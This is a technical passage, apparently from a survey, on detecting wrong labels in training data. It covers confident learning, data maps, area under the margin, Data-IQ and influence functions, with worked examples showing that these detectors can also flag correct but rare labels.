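| Example | Label | $\hat p_A$ | $\hat p_B$ | Threshold reached | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | A | No |
| A2 | A | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | No |
| A3 | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | B | Yes |
| B1 | B | 0.10 | 0.90 | B | No |
| B2 | B | 0.30 | 0.70 | B | No |
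| B3 | B | 0.65 | 0.35 | A | Yes |

Adding a fourth example labelled A, with a probability of 0.5 for each class, lowers the threshold for A to 0.6. The new example still reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it. Northcutt and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it keeps out images that belong to none of the classes. But the method also leaves out evenly split examples with wrong labels. It does flag B3, although the model is only moderately uncertain about it. If its probability of 0.35 is accurate, about a third of examples like B3 carry the label B, and those labels could all be correct.

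The next step scales each row of the confident joint so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label, then divides by the total number of examples $n$:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

Northcutt and colleagues call this calibration. Here, four examples carry the label A, but the method has counted only three of them, two as A and one as B. Scaling turns these counts into 2.67 and 1.33. The row for B stays at two as B and one as A, so the estimated share of wrong labels is $(1.33 + 1)/7$, or one third. Scaling treats the uncounted example as no more likely to be mislabeled than the counted ones, though uncounted examples are the ones the model classifies with the least confidence.

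The last step is pruning, which means removing suspect examples before training the final model. The simplest method removes the flagged examples, here A3 and B3. *Prune by class* uses the calibrated estimate of how many labels are wrong in each class and removes that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. *Prune by noise rate* does the same for each pair of classes, starting with the examples where the probability of the other label most exceeds that of the recorded label.

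These versions treat evenly split cases differently. With 100 copies of each of the seven examples, the method would flag 100 of the 400 labelled A, but the calibrated estimate would be 133 errors. Pruning by class would then remove the 100 copies of A3 and 33 of the 100 evenly split examples, although nothing distinguishes those 33 from the other 67. Northcutt and colleagues used the simplest version by default, but their software package, Cleanlab, now defaults to pruning by noise rate. Two teams that report using confident learning may therefore have removed different records.

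The thresholds help most when one class is rare. Suppose braking records are scarce, so the model gives "brake" labels an average probability of 0.3 and "do not brake" labels an average of 0.95. If the model gives a correct "brake" label a probability of 0.4, a filter that compares each label with the most probable class would reject it. Confident learning would keep it, because 0.4 is above the "brake" threshold of 0.3 and 0.6 is below the "do not brake" threshold of 0.95.

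### The conditions for finding every error

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In the notation of Oyen and colleagues, $\eta_{ik}(x)$ becomes a constant $\eta_{ik}$, so annotators would be as likely to call a fox a dog in a sharp photograph as in a blurred one. To support the assumption, Northcutt and colleagues note that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. This is a good reason to let error rates differ between pairs of classes, but it doesn't show that the rates are the same for every leopard. Research summarised in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) found that mislabelled records often lie near the boundaries between classes, which is evidence against the assumption.

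Their first theorem also assumes ideal probabilities, which means the model's predicted probabilities for an example equal the rates at which annotators give each label to examples of that true class. Suppose A and B are equally common, and annotators mislabel 10% of true As as B and 20% of true Bs as A. An ideal model gives every true A a probability of 0.9 for A, and every true B a probability of 0.8 for B. The thresholds are then about 0.77 for A and 0.72 for B. Every true A reaches only A's threshold and every true B reaches only B's, whatever their recorded labels, so the method flags every wrong label and no correct ones.

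This works because a threshold is an average. Among the examples labelled A, the true As all have the same probability of A, which is higher than that of the others. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so true As always reach the threshold. The theorem requires each label to be more common on its own class than on any other. It also requires each class to receive its correct label more often than any single wrong one, so that the method chooses correctly when an example reaches several thresholds.

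Real models don't produce ideal probabilities, so Northcutt and colleagues extend the result to probabilities with certain kinds of error. If a model adds 0.1 to the probability of "fox" for every image, the threshold for "fox" also rises by 0.1 and the guesses stay the same. Errors that vary between images are harmless if they are small enough. In their example, a photograph of a dog carries the label "fox", the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", and the ideal probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The method still identifies the dog if the model is wrong by less than 0.4 on "fox" and less than 0.1 on "dog". In effect, the theorem assumes that no error pushes a probability across a threshold, which an engineer can't check without knowing the true labels.

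### Why the conditions fail where classes overlap

A model can't produce ideal probabilities where classes overlap. It would have to give one set of probabilities to every true "brake" record and a different set to every true "do not brake" record, even when the two have the same distance and speed. The noise assumption is also least likely to hold there, because these records are among the hardest to label.

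For example, a perfect model gives each of the 1,000 braking records a 0.7 probability of "brake". If these records are the whole training set, the thresholds are 0.7 for "brake" and 0.3 for "do not brake". Every record reaches both thresholds, so the method picks the more probable label, "brake", and flags all 300 "do not brake" labels.

If we add 1,000 clear-cut records of each kind, and the model gives each one the right label with a probability of 1, the thresholds rise to about 0.88 and 0.84. The original records reach neither threshold, so adding records from other situations cuts the number of flags from 300 to zero. Both results would be the same whether the 300 labels were mistakes or correct descriptions of dry roads.

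Confident learning is more likely to flag correct labels as wrong when their class is rare. If only 20 of 1,000 records with identical inputs are labeled "brake", a perfect model gives each of the 1,000 a 0.98 probability of "do not brake". If that probability averages 0.95 across all training records labeled "do not brake", the method flags all 20 "brake" labels.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

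In the original 2019 experiments, Northcutt and colleagues switched CIFAR-10 labels at random, with probabilities that depended only on the class, so their noise assumption held by design. With 20% of labels wrong and the errors spread over all pairs of classes, the simplest version of confident learning found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% wrong and the errors concentrated in fewer pairs, it found 84% of the wrong labels, and 77% of those it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged images in the 40% case raised the final model's test accuracy from 57.3% to 86.9%. With 70% wrong and the errors concentrated in the same way, accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 34.5%.

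Confident learning was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using labels that nobody had deliberately altered. The largest off-diagonal entry in the confident joint was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile". It counted another 433 labelled "missile" as "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so both labels can be correct for the same picture, but ImageNet allows only one. The method also moved 417 images from a class called "maillot", a type of swimsuit, to a second class with the same name, which the creators of ImageNet had included by accident. The class definitions are at fault in these cases. Relabelling individual images would only move them between overlapping or duplicate classes, but merging the two "maillot" classes would remove that conflict.

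Northcutt and colleagues then had people check 500 of the flagged images. In 58% they found a labeling error, a problem with the class definitions or more than one valid label. The other 42% had none of these problems, so deleting every flagged image would discard many good examples. Even so, removing suspect images, up to 10% of the training set, slightly improved accuracy.

A weak model can also cause false alarms. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that averages information about short sequences of words. The method flagged sarcastic reviews whose star ratings were probably right, because the classifier couldn't use the information in the text that supported those ratings.

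Confident learning has missed far more errors in some real data than in the CIFAR-10 tests. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares its output with a review of 40,000 scanned pages sorted by document type. The review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages, while confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With default settings, it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page whose predicted type differed from its label caught 23.5% to 38.4% of the bad labels, but about half or more of those flags were false alarms. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes the same tendency in medical imaging, where confident learning raises few false alarms but misses many wrong labels.

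### Calibrating the model's probabilities

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the examples given a probability of 0.7 for a class belong to it. Calibrating the confident joint is different and means scaling it. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that training on wrong labels makes a model less well calibrated, which distorts the estimate of how many labels are wrong. The thresholds cancel an error that shifts every probability for a class by the same amount, but not errors that vary between examples.

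Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested calibration on 19 sets of text and tabular data. The labels came from simple rules, such as treating any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive. The researchers adjusted each model's probabilities using a separate calibration set, removed the least trusted examples and trained a final classifier on the rest. One of their four detectors, which they call CleanLab, scores each label by its average out-of-sample probability but does not build the confident joint.

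With this detector, Platt scaling, a calibration method, lowered the final classifier's test loss (a measure of its errors) on 14 data sets, raised it on three and made no difference on two. On Amazon reviews, the loss fell from 0.59 to 0.35, close to the 0.33 that Chibane and colleagues got by removing all the wrong labels and no others. They also tried an existing adjustment that centres each class's probabilities on the average that confident learning uses as its threshold. It helped on six data sets and hurt on five, so correcting for class averages may not be enough.

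Uncalibrated detectors also removed examples from minority classes disproportionately, whereas calibrated ones removed them at about the same rate as other examples. In a collection of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five messages whose labels one uncalibrated detector rated least reliable were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the five lowest-rated messages included two spam messages wrongly labelled as legitimate.

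Chibane and colleagues recommend calibration even when the calibration set contains wrong labels. Their results give little support for that, since detectors calibrated on such data did about as well as uncalibrated ones. Calibration helped when the calibration examples were correctly labelled. A few dozen were enough, and gains levelled off in the hundreds. Chibane and colleagues also assume that each input has exactly one true class, which rules out overlap. Calibration could not have resolved the braking conflict, because the perfect model in that example was already calibrated.

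Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a neural network's output probabilities don't show how uncertain the model itself is. They ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and used the variation between its predictions as a further signal. This found wrong labels more accurately than standard confident learning on four image data sets. They too left aside errors that depend on the individual image.

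### Loss functions that ignore hard examples

Another way to improve the probabilities is to stop the model from fitting wrong labels during training. The usual loss for an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is largest when $p$ is small, so a wrong label can have a strong effect on the model. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested two alternatives:

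$$\text{Blurry Loss} = -p^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \text{Piecewise-zero Loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & p \le c \\ -\log p & p > c \end{cases}$$

Piecewise-zero Loss ignores any example whose recorded label has a predicted probability $p$ of $c$ or less. Blurry Loss trains the model away from the recorded label when $p$ is below $e^{-1/\gamma}$, which is about 0.29 for $\gamma = 0.8$.

Pellegrino and colleagues used these losses inside confident learning and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flags that are right. A perfect detector scores 1. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random, both losses raised F1 from 0.769 to 0.912. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 10% of its labels flipped, Blurry Loss raised F1 from 0.503 to only 0.507, and Piecewise-zero Loss raised it to 0.510.

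Generalized Cross Entropy, an older loss, had already reached 0.909 on CIFAR-10, so most of the large gain there isn't specific to the new losses. The small remaining difference could come from tuning, because Pellegrino and colleagues reported the new losses at their best settings for each data set and noise level but ran the older ones at recommended settings.

Both losses treat a label the model finds improbable as probably wrong, which would be dangerous for the 20 "brake" records in 1,000. An accurate model gives those labels a probability of 0.02, which is below the best cutoff for CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, $c = 0.04$. With that cutoff, the 20 records would stop affecting training, while the other 980 would keep pushing the probability of "brake" towards zero. Once that probability fell below about 1%, it would no longer justify braking, even if a missed stop counted as 100 times as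 harmful as a needless one.

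## What can be learned from how a model trains on each example?

Confident learning checks each label with a model that never trained on it. Other methods train on every label and record how the model comes to fit each one. Neural networks usually train in *epochs*, or passes through the training set, and they tend to fit correct labels earlier than wrong ones. An engineer who saves the model's outputs after every epoch therefore gets evidence about the labels from a single training run. Some influence methods instead save versions of the model itself during training and sum gradients, which measure how each example pushes the model to change.

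### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, describe each example by two numbers. If $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label after epoch $e$, and training lasts $E$ epochs, then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \mu)^2}$$

They call the mean $\mu$ *confidence* and the standard deviation $\sigma$ *variability*. A *data map* plots one against the other and has three named regions:

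- *Easy-to-learn* examples have high confidence and low variability. The model predicts the recorded label throughout training.
- *Hard-to-learn* examples have low confidence and low variability. The model almost never predicts the recorded label.
- *Ambiguous* examples have high variability, because the model keeps changing its estimate.

The regions have no fixed boundaries. The map always curves because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $\sigma^2$ can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is confidence and $\sigma$ is variability. Variability can reach 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, but only about 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95.

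Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four language data sets with RoBERTa-large, a network pre-trained on text. They then trained new models, each on a third of the examples. One data set was WinoGrande, in which each item is a sentence with a gap and two options for filling it. They also tested the WinoGrande models on WSC, a similar test that other researchers collected separately.

| Training examples | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
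|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The most ambiguous third of the examples was the most useful for training, but models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% or less did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy-to-learn examples was enough for the model to learn.

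### Finding flipped labels on the map

Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model to test whether wrong labels end up in the hard-to-learn region. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence, and some also became more variable. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one that used only variability reached an F1 of 70%. This was an easy test because they flipped only easy-to-learn examples, and annotators probably make more of their mistakes on harder ones.

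The confidence classifier flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples when run on the original labels in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Two of the researchers then re-annotated a sample without seeing the labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples in the sample to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. At those rates, about 11,400 flagged examples and 19,400 unflagged ones would be mislabelled or ambiguous, but the 4% is based on only about two examples.

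In WinoGrande, the classifier flagged 31 of 40,000 examples. The re-annotation figures were 67% and 13%, but they are hard to interpret because the paper describes a sample of 50 flagged examples, which is more than the total it reports. If 31 is roughly right, the classifier flagged almost none of the hard-to-learn third. Deleting that third as suspect would have removed some of the most useful training data.

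### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use *logits*, the scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. For an example with recorded label $y$ and logits $z_k^{(t)}$ at epoch $t$, the *area under the margin*, or AUM, over $T$ epochs is

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k \ne y} z_k^{(t)}\right]$$

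The term in brackets is the margin, which is negative when the network scores another class higher than the labelled one. A photograph of a bird labelled "dog" has a negative margin for most of training, because all the correctly labelled birds push the network towards "bird" and only this photograph's label pushes it towards "dog".

The method also needs a cutoff, which Pleiss and colleagues get by creating labels they know are wrong. With $N$ examples in $c$ classes, they move $N/(c+1)$ randomly chosen examples into a made-up class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090 images. The network can fit these *threshold samples* only by memorising them. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of their AUM values, and the method flags any remaining example at or below it. They then train again with different threshold samples, so that they can check the examples used as threshold samples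 in the first run. They stop both runs before the network memorises the wrong labels.

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. On the original CIFAR-100, removing 13% of the images lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, removing 2.7% of the images barely changed the error.

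AUM does much worse when annotators consistently confuse one class with another. When 40% of each CIFAR-10 class was relabelled as a single other class, filtering with AUM reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Pleiss and colleagues explain that the network then gives the wrong label a fairly high probability, while the made-up class used to set the cutoff stays rare, so the cutoff is too low to catch the errors.

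For the 1,000 braking records, the number of classes can therefore decide whether the method flags anything. With two classes, the method moves a third of the records to the made-up class, leaving about 467 labelled "brake" and 200 labelled "do not brake". Once the network has learned these proportions, the margin is $\ln(200/467) \approx -0.85$ for "do not brake" and $\ln(333/467) \approx -0.34$ for the threshold samples, so the method flags every "do not brake" label. If the network instead chose among ten manoeuvres, only one record in eleven would move to the made-up class. The "do not brake" margin would stay at about $-0.85$, but the margin for the threshold samples would fall to $\ln(1/7) \approx -1.95$, so the method would flag none of the "do not brake" labels. Neither result depends on whether those labels are correct.

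### AUM on text

In *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021) found that AUM filtering gave little benefit on text with DistilBERT, a small language model. One of their data sets was SST-2, a set of film-review phrases labelled positive or negative. Filtering raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.3% when 40% of the SST-2 labels were flipped, and by about half a percentage point when 20% were flipped. It removed 60% to 65% of the flipped labels, along with many correct ones. On the original labels, the recommended 99th-percentile cutoff consistently gave worse results than no filtering.

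Their other data set, CoLA, suggests a reason. It labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or not, and often contains several versions of one sentence. "The boy's loud playing of the piano drove everyone crazy" is acceptable, but other arrangements of almost the same words are not. Talukdar and colleagues found that the model relied on superficial features, such as which words occurred together. In each group of similar sentences, it favoured the label whose sentences were most alike in wording and structure, even when the other label was more common. Sentences with the other label then got low AUM values, although most of those labels were correct and the text contained the information that determined them.

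*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compared many such scores on images and tables. None was best in every test, but the most reliable combined the two approaches. It averaged each class's probability over all epochs, then took the margin between the recorded label and the most probable other class. With only two classes, this ranks examples exactly as confidence does.

### Data-IQ's split of the variance

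Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, object that variability can miss the examples a model is least sure about. They treat the model's prediction as a random draw that matches the recorded label with probability $p_e$, and split its variance into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e (p_e-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e p_e(1-p_e)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

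The epistemic part is the square of a data map's variability. Data-IQ uses the aleatoric part instead. Three records from four epochs of training show the difference:

| Probability of the recorded label | Confidence | Variability | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.0075 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

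On a data map, the record that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 is in the hard-to-learn region, so its label is probably wrong. The alternating record is in the ambiguous region. The constant record has zero variability, so it falls outside that region, even though the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 throughout training. The constant record's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25, the highest possible value.

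Data-IQ calls an example *easy* or *hard* only if its aleatoric part is below the median for the training set. Of these examples, the easy ones have confidence above an upper cutoff, and the hard ones have confidence below a lower cutoff. All other examples are *ambiguous*. The alternating record is ambiguous as long as the two cutoffs lie on either side of 0.5.

Because Data-IQ uses the median uncertainty as its threshold, an example's group depends on the rest of the data. If the model gives the typical label a steady probability of 0.95, the median is about 0.05. The record that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.12, which is above the median, so Data-IQ classifies it as ambiguous. It would be classified as hard only if the model were less certain about most of the training set.

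The term "aleatoric" is also misleading, because the value depends on the model as well as the data. A model that has learned nothing and gives every label in a two-class problem a probability of 0.5 produces the maximum value for every example, however clear the data are. Since the two parts add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, Data-IQ combines the same information as a data map in a different way.

Data-IQ describes the braking conflict better than a data map does. A perfect model gives the 300 "do not brake" labels a steady probability of 0.3. A data map would show them with low confidence and no variability, close to where wrong labels collect. Data-IQ would probably classify them as ambiguous because their aleatoric uncertainty is 0.21, but this value would be the same if all 300 labels were mistakes. For the 20 "brake" labels among 1,000 identical records, the steady probability is 0.02 and the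 aleatoric uncertainty is also about 0.02, so Data-IQ would probably classify them as hard, as a data map would.

### Stability across models

Seedat and colleagues trained different models to similar accuracy on four medical data sets and compared how consistently each method ranked the patients across models. Data-IQ's rankings were the most consistent on all four data sets. On records of seriously ill hospital patients, its groups looked similar for a neural network and three kinds of boosted decision trees, while the data maps differed considerably. Data-IQ also responded more clearly than data maps when the researchers added informative features.

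Results for the other methods come from different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Pleiss and colleagues report a rank correlation of 98% between AUM values from different image networks. For data maps, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the same model from five random starting points and found average correlations of at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. They also warn that an example can change region when the map is built with a different architecture.

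Stable groups are useful if several teams work on the same data, but stability isn't evidence that the groups are right. Every accurate model would give the 20 "brake" labels a low probability, so all of them would flag those labels as suspect.

### Wrong labels and rare correct cases

A model gives a label low confidence when most similar examples have a different label. The label may be wrong, or it may be correct and the example unusual. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare. If a training set contains only one example of a subpopulation, the model has to memorise that example's label because no other example supports it. When a wrong label is in a common subpopulation, similar examples show what the label should be. But the paper adds that, in most benchmark data sets, wrong labels are mainly on atypical examples,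 which makes them hard to tell from correct labels on rare cases.

In the medical data, Data-IQ's hard group contained severely ill patients who survived and less severely ill patients who died. Seedat and colleagues attribute these outcomes to chance rather than recording errors. Relabelling the survivors as deaths would make the data easier to learn, but the new labels would be wrong.

More training can help distinguish wrong labels from rare examples. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a training set into halves. They train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half and record when the network stops predicting each label from the first. The network forgets wrong labels quickly, because similar examples in the second half contradict them, but forgets rare examples slowly,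 because little in the second half concerns them.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed at random, this forgetting time had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 94% of the time. Measures from ordinary training had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.90. Maini and colleagues also built a version of CIFAR-100 in which some subgroups were much rarer than others. Forgetting time had little relation to how rare a subgroup was.

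The method can't resolve exact contradictions. A network can't fit both labels on the braking records, so it never learns the minority label and therefore can't forget it. For near-duplicates, the network could memorise 20 "brake" labels among 980 others, but the other half of the data would probably contain the same imbalance. Training on that half would then make the network forget the "brake" labels quickly, as it forgets incorrect labels.

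### Data maps for language models

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so confidence has to be redefined for a whole sequence. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) defines it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the recorded answer, averaged over epochs. This average can hide a small but serious error. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and one wrong digit has 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.86, only slightly lower than the 0.90 it would be if every token had a probability of 0.9. An engineer looking for wrong answers would do better to also examine the least probable tokens.

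Recent work on language models has mainly used data maps to select training examples, not to find wrong labels. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the examples with the lowest confidence or the highest variability. Across three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was often as good or better, although selecting by variability was among the best methods on one set. They also trained OLMo 2 on subsets of a varied mixture of 50,000 examples. After training on the most variable 1%, it scored 7.5% on difficult reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% after training on a random 1%. With 5% of the data, selecting by variability did slightly better than random selection, at 49.7% to 48.8%.

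Their explanation is that difficult examples come from too narrow a part of the data. They grouped the examples by similarity and measured how far each selection departed from the mix of groups in the full set. Larger departures were associated with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). The correlation does not prove the explanation, but it fits the earlier failure of small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande.

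*Hidden Cartographer* (2026) combines confidence and variability into one score for choosing training examples and penalises examples far from the median on either measure. The penalty should exclude many wrong answers, but it would also exclude correct answers to unusual questions, which a safety-critical system may need most.

Training examples written by language models can produce different maps from human-written ones. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) mapped both kinds of text with several models, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Examples generally kept similar positions on the map when the model changed, but some synthetic ones were easier for one model and harder for another. When Gemma 3 27B generated posts labelled with several emotions, their map had no hard-to-learn region, although the map of human-written posts did.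 An empty hard-to-learn region therefore doesn't show that a synthetic data set covers the difficult cases.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested whether wrong labels explain why some preference examples are difficult for language models. It ranked the examples by loss and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance didn't recover, so the paper concludes that label noise isn't the main cause. That conclusion is reasonable, but flipping every label in a group corrects more labels than it spoils only if over half of them are wrong. Performance would therefore not recover even if a quarter of the hardest labels were wrong.

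## Can influence functions find the labels that do harm?

A data map shows which labels a model has trouble fitting, but such a label may do little damage to the model's other predictions. To measure the damage, an engineer could delete one example, retrain the model and compare its errors before and after. This is *leave-one-out retraining*, and testing every example in a set of 50,000 takes 50,000 retrainings. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of each deletion from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

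### The effect of one example on a test loss

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss, written $\bar L(\theta)$. If example $z$ then gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimise

$$\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

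At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. The gradient of the average loss was already zero at $\hat\theta$. Near $\hat\theta$, it changes at a rate set by the *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. Keeping only terms proportional to $\epsilon$ gives

$$0 \approx H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

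Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of $z$ on that loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If the influence is positive, extra weight on $z$ raises the test loss, so $z$ harms that prediction. Deleting $z$ is the same as adding a weight of $-1/n$ to it, which changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples. When few of them constrain the model in the direction $z$ pushes it, $z$ has more influence.

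A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient in many small steps. On handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining for a simple linear classifier. The correlation with retraining was 0.86 for a neural network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not finished training.

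### Self-influence in a model with one parameter

The test loss is useful only if the test labels are right. Without trusted test labels, an engineer can measure how strongly training on an example changes the model's loss on that same example. This *self-influence* is usually written as a positive number, $\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. A wrong label should score high because no similar example supports it, so the model fits it largely because that example is in the training set.

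A simple model outputs one number $\theta$ for every input, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ for label $y$. The best $\theta$ is the average label. The gradient is $\theta - y$ and the Hessian is 1, so self-influence is $(\theta-y)^2$.

| Training labels | $\theta$ | Example | Self-influence | Influence on a test case labelled 1 | Influence on a test case labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | Each 1 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | +0.1875 |
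| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | The 0 | 0.5625 | +0.1875 | −0.5625 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Each 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Each 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The odd label in the first set has nine times the self-influence of the others. In the second set, the labels are evenly split and all have the same score, so none stands out, even if half are wrong. A test case with a trusted label would break the tie, but someone has to supply that label.

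With so few examples, the estimates are rough. Deleting the odd label moves $\theta$ to 1 and raises the loss on that example by 0.219, while the formula predicts $0.5625/4 \approx 0.141$. The relative error shrinks as the training set grows.

For the 1,000 braking records, the same model gives $\theta = 0.7$ and a self-influence of 0.49 for each "do not brake" label, compared with 0.09 for each "brake" label. When only 20 of the 1,000 records are labelled "brake", each of those 20 labels has a self-influence of 0.96, and each of the others has 0.0004. As with the earlier detectors, the scores do not depend on whether the minority labels are mistakes.

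Self-influence finds random mistakes. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or legitimate, then simulated a reviewer who checks labels in order of self-influence. The reviewer found the flipped labels sooner this way than by checking the emails with the highest loss first, which suggests that the Hessian adds useful information.

### TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the model during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version that adds up how much the loss on $z'$ falls each time the model trains on $z$. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, this assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. The practical version uses $k$ saved copies of the model, called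 checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the size of the training steps around it. The sign is opposite to Koh and Liang's, so a positive score means $z$ helped. Setting $z' = z$ gives self-influence, which is now a sum of squared gradient lengths.

Pruthi and colleagues replaced 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, each with the wrong class that a correctly trained network had scored highest for that image. They then ranked the images with TracIn and with influence functions, using only the network's last layer for both. TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions placed fewer than half in theirs. More than half of the labels a reviewer checked in TracIn's top fifth would still be correct, because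 it holds 10,000 images and only 5,000 labels in the whole set are wrong.

The choice of checkpoints can change how the labels rank. If the one-parameter model starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains on the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, it passes through $\theta = 0.375$, where the squared gradient is 0.39 for each 1 and 0.14 for the odd label. With a checkpoint saved there, the odd label would rank as the least suspicious. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after the model has converged, when the gradients are tiny.

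### Harmful labels that are correct

One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows that a correct label can be harmful. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. A model trained on the remaining records made many errors on children in the test set.

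For one such error, the records of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient's. The records of the three who had returned to hospital were harmful to the prediction, and the record of the one who had not was helpful. All four labels were correct. Deleting the three harmful records would leave the model with only one child to learn from. The remedy is to restore the 20 missing records.

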